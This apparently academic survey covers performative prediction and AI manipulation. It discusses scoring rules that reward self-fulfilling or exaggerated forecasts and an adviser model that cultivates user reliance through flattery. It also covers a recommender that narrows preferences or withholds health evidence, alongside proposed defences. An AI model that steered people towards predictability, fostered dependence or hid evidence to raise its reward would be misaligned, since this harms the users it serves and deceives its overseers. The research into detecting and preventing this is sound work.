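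### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Lower is better for both the Brier loss and the log loss. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log loss is surprise, measured here in nats (using natural logarithms) instead of bits.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The Brier and log losses are both strictly proper. Suppose Ines will go to choir practice with probability 0.7 and the assistant forecasts f. Its expected Brier loss is

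(0.7 − f)² + 0.7 × 0.3.

The first term is the forecast's error, which is zero only if f is 0.7. The second term, 0.21, is the variance of the outcome, and the assistant incurs it whatever it forecasts. An honest forecast therefore gets the best score, provided that the forecast affects only the first term. If the forecast can also change the 0.7, it affects both terms, and the argument fails. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956, though most later work leaves it implicit.

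### Two forecasts that both come true

Now suppose Ines is undecided about choir and takes the forecast as a hint. If the assistant says 0.5, she goes half the time, and if it says 0.9, she goes nine times in ten. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, meaning that each is accurate once the assistant has made it.

| Forecast | How often she then goes | Error | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss (nats) |
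|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.325 |

The assistant tells the truth either way, but its loss is much lower if it says 0.9. A forecast of 0.1 would score exactly as well as 0.9 if it were also self-fulfilling. The score therefore gives the assistant a reason to prefer that Ines reliably does one or the other, but no reason to prefer choir to an evening at home. SMiRL's familiarity reward has the same effect, but here the designer asked only for accuracy.

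*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this concern about any AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, because such an AI could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. But only experiments on people can show how far they actually move towards forecasts about themselves.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

So far the assistant has chosen between two accurate forecasts, but it can often do better with an inaccurate one. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a forecast that moves the event's probability towards the forecast. If the event had probability p before the forecast f, its new probability is αf + (1 − α)p, where α measures the forecast's influence. Chan proves that if α is above zero, no strictly proper scoring rule makes p the best forecast, unless p is 0, 0.5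 or 1.

The assistant gains by exaggerating slightly because a small error adds less to its expected Brier penalty than it removes by making the outcome more predictable. Let p be 0.7 and α be 0.2. If the assistant raises its forecast from 0.70 to 0.71, Ines goes to choir with probability 0.702, so the forecast is off by 0.008. The squared error adds 0.00006 to the expected penalty, but the variance of the outcome falls by 0.0008, which is more than ten times as much. The assistant keeps gaining by exaggerating until the forecast reaches 0.77, when Ines goes 71% of the time. If α is 0.5, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 1, and she goes 85% of the time.

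Chan also considers forecasts that undermine themselves, such as when voters stay home because their candidate looks certain to win. The best forecast is then more moderate than p, because a more extreme one would make the result harder to predict. The distortion changes direction, but it still favours the more predictable outcome.

Fines for misreporting reduce the distortion but don't remove it. In Chan's model, an audit is more likely to catch a forecaster the further its report is from p, so a slight exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected fine. Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a flat fee and still fine it for misreporting, so that it gains nothing from the outcome. This could work for an economist on a salary, but Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The audit also works only if someone can find out what p was.

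*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a different standard of honesty: a forecast should be accurate after people have heard it. In one example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Under the Brier rule, the 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected loss of 0.09. But the paper's formula implies that if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, one follows 94.6% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.054. The AI would therefore score best by announcing a bank run that an accurate forecast of 10% would probably have avoided.

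This problem is provably general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-fulfilling but another forecast scores better. If the link between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

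### Two outcomes, and more than two

A designer who can limit a forecast's influence can also limit its error. Let L be the most that the outcome's probability can change per unit change in the forecast. In Chan's first model, L is α. For yes-or-no questions, bounds from Oesterheld and colleagues imply an error of at most L/2 with the Brier rule and about 0.22L with the log rule. When L is 0.2, these limits are 0.10 and 0.045.

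They also show that, for yes-or-no questions, some scoring rule makes the error as small as the designer likes for any known L. The rule does this by penalizing some mistakes far more heavily than others. With L at 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01 in their measure of distance, it penalizes a small error near a probability of 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.005, the ratio is about 130,000. An AI trained on such a score might hardly learn to forecast near 1/2. Every rule that meets a tight tolerance has this defect.

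With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to L. For Ines, this limit applies to "What will she do on Tuesday?", which has many possible answers, but not to "Will she go to choir?", which has only two.

A scoring rule that ensures accuracy still gives some accurate forecasts better scores than others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a self-fulfilling forecast between other self-fulfilling forecasts never scores best among them, so the AI in the bank example would never choose 60%. This limitation is more serious than the lopsided stakes for a designer worried about steering, because both forecasts in the choir example were already accurate.

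### Setting forecasters against each other

A forecast often affects the outcome because somebody uses it to make a decision. In that case, the assistant can give a separate forecast for each option, which removes one kind of influence but creates another.

Suppose Ines has a 50% chance of enjoying a concert and a 25% chance of enjoying a swim, and she picks whichever the assistant rates higher. If the assistant is honest, she goes to the concert, and the assistant's expected log loss is 0.693. If it says she has only a 20% chance of enjoying the concert, she swims, and its expected loss is 0.562. Nobody discovers the lie, because she never goes to the concert. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes these numbers from Othman and Sandholm. In 2010 they proved that no score for a single forecaster avoids this problem if the person always takes the option that looks best and the score treats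 all outcomes alike.

Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the other's. Swimming is easier to forecast, but if Ines swims, both forecasters benefit equally, so neither gains by pushing her towards it. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose one forecaster says 20% for the concert while the other honestly says 50%, and Ines believes the more favourable forecast for each option. She goes to the concert, where the honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.693 and the liar 0.916, so the honest one gains 0.223 and the liar loses the same amount.

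Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the person takes her best option and both forecasts for that option are honest. An equilibrium here is a situation where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition guarantees this result, so a designer can't expect to get it by accident.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight options. Training could exploit the effect of a forecast on a simulated person's choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the options the person took but less accurate overall, and the person's results soon stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The version that compared two slightly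 different forecasts from the same network reduced it faster than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the same facts and reach an equilibrium. In practice, one may know something about Ines that the other doesn't, although Hudson's networks coped with some disagreement. The options must also be specific enough that a forecast affects the outcome only by changing which one is chosen. In Hudson's example, a professor choosing a restaurant may order something cheap because a forecast said she wouldn't enjoy her meal. Similarly, Ines may enjoy the concert less because the assistant told her to expect little, and the guarantee doesn't cover that effect.

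### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues start from an earlier problem, that an accurate forecast may not exist. If forecasting many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing that prevents them, and forecasting few leads to an outbreak, every forecast is wrong. A pair of conditional forecasts, one for distancing and one for no distancing, can still be right. Boeken and colleagues prove that accurate conditional forecasts always exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, such as whether people distance. Without that assumption, sometimes none exist.

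Ordinary scores still fail for these forecasts because they can reward lying. In the concert example, the assistant's expected Brier loss is 0.25 if it is honest and 0.19 if it lies about the concert. Boeken and colleagues propose two ways to correct this.

A designer can reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the person, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. Suppose an enjoyable evening is worth 1 to Ines and any other evening 0. The concert is then worth 0.5 on average and the swim 0.25. If the accuracy bonus is capped at 0.2, it can't make up for the 0.25 that the forecaster loses by sending her swimming. The designer has to know what Ines values and the smallest difference in value between any two of her options. A forecaster rewarded in this way also has a reason to steer her towards whatever the reward formula ranks highest, so a mistake in the formula matters more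 than it would in a pure accuracy score.

The other correction goes directly to the source of the incentive. The expected Brier loss is (p − f)² + p(1 − p), and only the second term rewards predictability, so Boeken and colleagues remove it. The designer can't observe p, but can estimate it from several occasions with the same forecast. For one condition, the score is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

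where p̂ is how often the event happened in n occasions. On average, this equals the squared error alone. The forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 for choir practice then both have an expected loss of zero, and the assistant gains nothing by making Ines more regular. In the same way, a penalty on epistemic uncertainty removes most of the incentive that a penalty on total uncertainty creates.

This method works even if the forecast directly affects the outcome, as long as some accurate forecast exists. It also avoids the impossibility result for three or more outcomes, because it scores groups of outcomes instead of one at a time. However, it needs at least two independent occasions for each condition, which is hard to arrange with people. If Ines remembers last Tuesday's forecast, or didn't enjoy last Tuesday's rehearsal, this Tuesday is not a second draw from the same distribution. The method also makes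 the assistant indifferent between self-fulfilling forecasts, so it doesn't determine which one the assistant gives.

### Forecasters trained on the past

Designers can remove much of a forecaster's incentive to influence people by training it on events that are already over. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scoring rules for training a language model on 7,076 questions about news events with known outcomes. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date. On 965 new questions, its Brier loss fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 with either a Brier or a log reward. The model's forecasts in training could not change events that had already happened, so the score did not reward influence.

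A forecaster can still lack an incentive to influence outcomes when a designer later retrains it on outcomes that its own forecasts affected. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that treat the outcomes of the last forecast as given, fit the next forecast to them, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, these methods settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, but they don't select it for its score. In the bank example, their formula moves a forecaster that starts at 50% down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% up to 90%. The second forecaster helps cause a bank run without any incentive to do so, and a designer who looked only for incentives would miss this.

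Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data could still start choosing forecasts for their effects once it knows that people act on them. No experiment in these papers tests this on a deployed system.

### An adviser that gains from being relied on

A forecaster can gain from a single forecast. An adviser may gain more slowly, by changing how much a person relies on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a number e, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway. After each message, her reliance becomes

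e′ = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e),

where d is how quickly reliance fades and h is how strongly the message cultivates it, for example through flattery. The factor 1 − e is there because someone who already follows most of the advice has little reliance left to gain. If e starts at 0.1, h is 0.1 and d is 0, reliance rises to 0.19 after one message and 0.271 after two. If d is 0.05 instead, repeated cultivation takes it towards h/(h + d), or two-thirds.

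Oberman gives the everyday example of a driver who at first checks a navigation app's directions, stops checking because they are usually right, and after a year can't find the route alone. Her goals have not changed, and she never decided to depend on the app.

In the model, the adviser is rewarded for the person's approval. A plain, helpful answer gets the most immediate approval. A message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful and gets c less, but it raises approval in every later round, because someone who relies on the adviser rates the same answer more highly. Each unit of e adds α per round. Cultivating reliance therefore increases the adviser's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough.

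Suppose α = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01, d = 0 and the discount factor γ = 0.95. A cultivating message at the start of a session lowers reward by 0.100. In a 15-round session, the message adds 0.097 in discounted reward over the 14 later rounds, so the best policy never cultivates. In a 16-round session, it adds 0.102, so the best policy does cultivate. If the relationship has no length limit, the best policy cultivates for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and then only answers.

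The threshold between 15 and 16 rounds depends on these numbers. If messages cultivate reliance ten times as strongly (h = 0.1), the adviser gains by cultivating it in a session of only three rounds. A designer therefore can't choose a safe session length without measuring how quickly people come to rely on the adviser, and Oberman provides no such measurements. The gain or loss from cultivating reliance is also tiny near the threshold, so a real system might not learn to behave differently on either side of it.

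This adviser earns its reward from approval, and the model contains no reward for predictability, so any link between the two is an inference. The inference is plausible because an adviser knows what it has advised, which makes people who follow its advice easier for it to forecast. Suppose Ines, left alone, is equally likely to go out or stay in. If a share e of her behaviour follows the advice, she does what the assistant suggested with probability (1 + e)/2, and the assistant's expected Brier loss is (1 − e²)/4. Raising e from 0 to 0.1 lowers that loss by only 0.0025, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.0425. An adviser scored on accuracy would therefore gain much more from a person's last steps towards reliance than from the first, so Oberman's thresholds would not apply to it.

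### What caps and resets achieve

Checking the adviser once, at launch, achieves very little. No single message can shift behaviour by more than the current e, so every message passes a check against that limit even as e keeps growing. Oberman compares two stronger safeguards.

A *cap* keeps e below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. For example, Ines could let the assistant advise her on only one evening in ten. Oberman measures her loss as the difference between what she could be sure of achieving without an adviser and what she could be sure of achieving with one, whatever it said. In the simplest example, she chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one worth nothing to her, and the adviser recommends the easy one. Her loss per round is then e, so a cap of 0.1 limits it to 0.1.

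In general, the guarantee is much weaker, because a cap of ē only limits the total loss to ē/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.95, a cap of 0.02 limits the loss to 8 points out of a possible 20, and a cap of 0.05 or more guarantees nothing. A cap also leaves a reason to cultivate reliance up to the limit, and it can't undo earlier steering. If each message that Ines follows could commit her to something she can't reverse, a cap of 0.05 would still leave her with a 92% chance of being committed after 50 rounds.

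A *reset* returns e to its starting level after each session. If sessions are short enough, the adviser can't gain back what it loses by cultivating, so the incentive disappears. But a reset doesn't limit what an adviser could do within a session. With h at 0.1, constant cultivation could raise e from 0 to 0.77 in 15 rounds. A reset also doesn't undo earlier steering.

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, which is harder to achieve than it sounds, because deleting the assistant's records of Ines does not restore her habit of checking its advice. A designer can control the reward, however. If training never credits a message with approval that Ines gives in later sessions, the assistant gains no reward from cultivating her reliance for those sessions, even if she remembers earlier ones.

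A cap blocks useful advice along with harmful advice, and a reset removes the continuity that makes an assistant helpful. Oberman's model also leaves out two kinds of change that a reset does not undo. A person may lose the ability to manage alone, as the driver did, and her wants may change.

### Three questions to ask about a score

*Can the output change the person?* A forecast can't change Ines if she never sees it and nobody acts on it. If she does see it, the designer should assume it can change her until there is evidence that it doesn't.

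The designer can test whether the score rewards changing a person by imagining that she becomes more regular, or more reliant, while the system's honesty and accuracy stay the same. If the score improves, the system gains by changing her. The Brier and log losses both fail this test when a forecast can affect the outcome.

*Is the horizon long enough to include the gain from changing the person?* One step is enough for a self-fulfilling forecast, because the forecast is scored after the person has reacted to it. Cultivating reliance requires a longer horizon because the benefit comes later.

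| System | Can it change the person? | Does the score depend on the change? | Does the horizon reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster trained on past events (Turtel and colleagues) | Only after deployment | No | No |
| Forecast that Ines sees, with Brier or log loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one step |
| Two competing forecasters (Hudson) | Yes, through her choice | No, the gains cancel | Makes no difference |
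| Forecast scored on estimated error (Boeken and colleagues) | Yes | No | Makes no difference |
| Adviser rewarded for approval, 15 rounds (Oberman) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same adviser, 16 rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The horizon is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because it includes everything people do to select a system, not only the rewards in training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that nobody should select a predictor for its effects on the world. This rules out choosing between saved versions of a model by the errors they make after deployment. Suppose a company trains ten versions of the assistant on past events, gives each to a thousand users for three months, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. A version whose forecasts happened to make people more predictable has an advantage. The company's choice has a horizon of three months,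 even though the horizon in training was a single forecast. Simulated tests for hidden incentives should therefore include the selection step as well as the training.

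## Deciding which influence is acceptable and writing it into the objective

A designer can remove much of an agent's reason to make people predictable by penalising only its epistemic uncertainty, or by scoring its forecasts on estimated error alone. Neither change determines how the agent may influence people for other reasons. Ines may want her assistant to argue with her about sleep, teach her to cook or hold her to a resolution. To allow such influence and still prevent manipulation, the designer has to choose a test for distinguishing the two, and then find a formula that approximates that test.

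### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have proposed many tests for manipulation but agree on none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most of them into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

If "bypassing reason" means that the person doesn't deliberate at all, it covers almost nothing except subliminal advertising, and only if such advertising worked as people imagine. Extending it to any influence that isn't rational covers far too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. Newer versions count an influence as manipulative if it makes someone respond worse to her reasons. Massimo Renzo, for example, holds that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to reason in order to undermine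 her efforts to act on the reasons she has. This seems more accurate, but it doesn't settle which reasons count. How strong Ines's reasons for staying up late seem depends on whether one considers what she cares about tonight or what is good for her.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential alternative: "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers misdirection and much interface design, but not nagging, guilt trips or peer pressure, which are hard to miss. An assistant that openly pesters Ines into a duller but more predictable plan, as in Holtman's argument, would not count as manipulating her.

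The agent would fail Joel Rudinow's test, at least if it chose mornings when the person was tired. For Rudinow, someone manipulates a person by deceiving her or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers. This definition doesn't explain what the two methods have in common. Noggle's answer is that both get the person to make a mistake. Trickery gives her a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets her to act against her better judgement.

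The dispute is far from settled. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that counterexamples seriously undermine the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts, and it rejects the trickery account too. AI researchers still often use hidden influence as a working definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. That definition is sensible for studying chatbots with hidden incentives, but a designer who used it as the only test would allow an agent to pester users openly.

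Anne Barnhill's advice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is probably the most useful to a designer. She suggests identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. A designer can check separately for concealment, pressure and taking advantage of weak moments, without deciding which of them defines manipulation.

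### Agents that steer without intent

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with a mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria that apply to software. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence affects some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Under one proposed definition of *harm* that the paper discusses, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

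They do not combine the four into a definition, because each has exceptions. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it. A language model may manipulate without any incentive, because it learned from text in which people manipulate each other.

Philosophers disagree most sharply about whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and his co-authors think it does, so on their view a feed that narrows people's interests by accident does not manipulate them. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator must be pursuing some aim and be reckless about the means, but needn't be aware of intending to manipulate. Michael Klenk thinks the manipulator's fault is negligence, which here means disregarding whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the person. A feed that maximises viewing time fits Klenk's description well, since its reward is the same whether or not people have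 good reason to watch. The word "negligent" applies more naturally to the company that chose the reward than to the software.

To look for intent, Carroll and colleagues suggest changing how a system's actions affect people and watching whether it adapts to keep its influence. If Ines starts ignoring reminders and the assistant switches to messaging her friends, its influence looks planned. If it keeps sending reminders, the influence may be incidental. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also uses intent to separate a systematic pattern from chance.

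This is a good diagnostic, because changing the reward is more likely to help if the system is acting on the reward. But it is a poor test of which influence to permit, because Ines's evenings become equally narrow either way, and Carroll and colleagues stress that talking about a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

### A road sign, a feed and a questionnaire

Keep-left signs exist to make drivers predictable. The authority that puts them up has an incentive and an intention to influence drivers, but drivers can read the signs and know their purpose, and almost all of them benefit. The signs pass every test above, so wanting people to be predictable can't be what makes influence manipulative. A sign that warned of an invented accident to clear a lane would make drivers just as predictable but would fail most of the tests.

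A feed that quietly narrows someone's interests is harder to judge. If it earns more from people with narrow tastes because it predicts them better, it has an incentive to narrow tastes, provided its horizon is long enough. A short-sighted feed can also narrow tastes, even without that incentive. Users know that the feed recommends things, but probably not that it is changing what they like. Asking them is unreliable because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the question itself can prompt people to say yes. Whether the feed harms them depends on how their interests would have developed otherwise, which nobody observes.

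Reason-based accounts of manipulation have particular difficulty with a feed that narrows the range of videos it shows. Someone who watches each video because she enjoys that sort of video is responding to a reason every time, but she never considers the narrowing. A test applied to one recommendation at a time can therefore pass all of them without detecting it.

The questionnaire lies between these cases. Many AI systems learn from people's answers, and people can learn from an interface to answer in a form that the system's model can use. They can see the questions but usually aren't told the reason for them. Whether anyone should object depends largely on whether the interface changes what people value or only how they express it.

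### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

When trainers learn a reward function from human choices, they have to assume a *preference model*, a rule linking what a person values to the option she picks. If the rule is wrong, the algorithm infers her values incorrectly. Researchers usually look for a better rule, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose in line with the assumed rule.

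In the experiment, people compared pairs of short routes in a game where a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 at the goal. Under the *partial return* model of preferences, people favour the route that collects more points. Under the *regret* model, they favour the route whose moves are closer to the best available. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. One three-move route picks up two coins but ends nine moves away, while another heads straight for the goal. The coin route scores −1 and the direct route −3, so partial return gives an 88% chance that someone prefers the coin route. But the coin route lowers the best achievable total from 44 to 40, while the direct route keeps it at 44, so regret gives a 2% chance.

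Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions: displaying each route's partial return or regret beside it, teaching people to calculate one of these figures, and only rewording the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making. They judged success by how well the intended model predicted people's answers, measured as the average negative log probability it assigned to them.

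| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39 and 43, with 42 controls | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

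Displaying the figure is only a proof of concept, because calculating it requires the reward function, which nobody knows outside an experiment. In the new game, people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue. A further test, with ten people per group, added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. A question meant to make people judge routes by where they ended up had no significant effect in that direction, but it did shift their answers towards regret.

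In most conditions, the reward functions learned from the changed answers were also better, meaning that an agent trained on them more often played the game almost perfectly. The main exception was teaching partial return in the original game, which made the results worse.

The case for changing how people express their values is that an algorithm that misreads people serves them badly, and that no question is neutral anyway. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they know they are training a system. They add that even a perfect description of how people choose might be too hard to learn from. They aimed to change only how people expressed their values and leave the values alone, as a good form does.

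But the experiments can't show that training leaves people's values unchanged. The researchers taught every participant what coins and moves were worth, so nobody brought values of their own that the training could have changed. With real values, a question can also leave out what a person cares about. Asked which evening had better immediate outcomes, Ines might choose drinks over choir practice, although she goes to choir to prepare for a concert in June. Changing people is also not always necessary. In the new game, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return, so a designer could have got a closer fit by switching to the regret model instead of training people.

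I would be wrong to call this manipulation on the evidence here, since the training was open and limited to a game.

Using an interface to train the people who answer its questions is harder to defend if they don't know about the training or can't object to it. A designer can reduce this problem by explaining the purpose of the training and keeping a sample of answers to a neutral version of the question for comparison.

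### When a person's standards change too

In that game, the researchers could check a learned reward function against a fixed one, but outside the game a person's reward function may itself change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person by a *cognitive state* θ, which covers whatever affects how she evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the outside world and θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The designer therefore has to decide whether to use her evaluation from before the change, her evaluation from afterwards, or some combination.

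In their main example, a system can show conspiracy material to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates being shown it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him yields a net gain from the third showing onwards. Neither version of Bob is mistaken about what he wants, and no policy is best for both.

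Two other examples cause trouble for different objectives. In one, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. In the other, a recommender offers clickbait, which people rate highly at first but which then makes them distrust its recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a different answer to the question of whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Where it fails |
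|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, R_θₜ | Converts Bob, given three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, R_θ_H | Converts Bob, even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, R_θ₀ | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The one she would have had without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and can't help people improve on their natural course |
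| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave the course of her changes as it would have been | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct, R_θ* | Requires that choice, and can still push people away from θ* |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Permits only inaction in Bob's case |

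ParetoUD then picks a policy from those that pass, such that any other passing policy that is better for some cognitive states is worse for others. It is the only one of the eight objectives that guarantees no version of the person ends up worse off than if the system had never existed. However, one dissenting version can block a change that all the others would welcome. The other seven objectives avoid this veto but lack the guarantee.

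The examples are tiny, and each shows only that an objective can fail, not how often it would. The paper's other point is harder to dismiss: changing the story while keeping the mathematics can reverse people's judgement of the influence. If piano lessons that Bob hates until he can play replace the conspiracy material, the same numbers fit a case in which many people would thank the system. A rule that depends only on those numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so distinguishing them requires further information, such as whether Bob agreed to the lessons or whether he changed for good reasons.

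Existing recommenders that maximise total engagement come close to optimising real-time reward. Training language models on human ratings is usually close to optimising final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, and this can reward flattery. Shortening the horizon helps in Bob's case but makes the clickbait problem worse, so it isn't a general remedy.

### Penalising departures from a no-agent baseline

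A designer who can't say which changes are good may still be willing to trust the changes that would have happened anyway. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) build an objective on that idea. Let xₜ be the item a user chooses at step t, and uₜ her preferences at that time, so that the product xₜ·uₜ is how much she values it. The recommender maximises the expected sum over time of

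xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜⁿᵃᵗ.

Here u₀ stands for her initial preferences, and uₜⁿᵃᵗ for the "natural" preferences she would have had by then under a recommender that showed items at random. The same item therefore has to please her as she is, as she was, and as she would have been. With both weights set to 1, the values Carroll and colleagues used, the sum is proportional to ordinary engagement minus two penalties, which are a third of the gap between her present and initial valuations and a third of the gap between her present and natural ones.

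They tested it on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, most of them starting near 130 degrees. Users with preferences in some directions choose less randomly than others, and a recommender gets more engagement from them. Users' preferences also drift towards whatever they expect to enjoy more, given what the recommender shows. The recommender can therefore increase engagement by shifting users' preferences to directions where their choices are more predictable. The table gives average totals over ten-step histories.

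| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gathered users in one region and got the most engagement, from items that their earlier selves would have valued at about zero. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, but a company would notice it.

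Those figures come from training directly on the simulated users. In practice, a designer would train against a model of users learned from logs, so the researchers also tried that, using 10,000 logged histories. The penalised recommender did almost as well as before. The learned model estimated its total across the three measures at 15.15, and the true total was 15.52. For the unpenalised recommender, the model estimated 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the manipulative recommender was about twice the true total. One would expect this overestimate from model exploitation, where the errors being exploited are in the model of people.

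The researchers built the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive. The simulation is therefore evidence that the penalty can work, but not that real feeds behave this way. A random recommender also isn't the same as no recommender, because even without deliberate selection, people still come to like some of what it happens to show them.

The objective protects people from any influence on their preferences, including good evidence. Suppose that, left alone, Ines would go on staying up late, valuing a late film at 5 and an early night at 2. The assistant could show her from her own records that her headaches follow short nights, after which she would value an early night at 8. With both weights at 1, the early night would then score 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, while the film scores 15 if nobody tells her about the headaches. So the assistant suggests the film and withholds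 the evidence, which preserves a harmful habit.

An invented health scare that changed her valuation by the same amount would also score 12. The formula depends on her final preferences, not on how they changed, so the designer needs another way to ensure that the influence is open. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* studies one option, an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation with a chatbot, and measures whether it helps by tracking shifts in people's beliefs.

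### Ignoring reward gained through the person

A penalty on change discourages an agent from influencing people even when the influence is a harmless by-product of good service. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead aims for an agent that may affect people but gains nothing from doing so.

The designer first marks part of the state as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Someone's political views are an example. Call this part Z. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

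U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is its total future reward and Z(ā) is how the delicate part would have developed under a default action ā. The action keeps all its other effects. Any reward that would reach the agent by way of a change in Z drops out of the calculation, because Z follows the default course whichever action the agent considers.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on its way to an ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as though the person will stay put, so it finds no gain in pushing and takes the long path.

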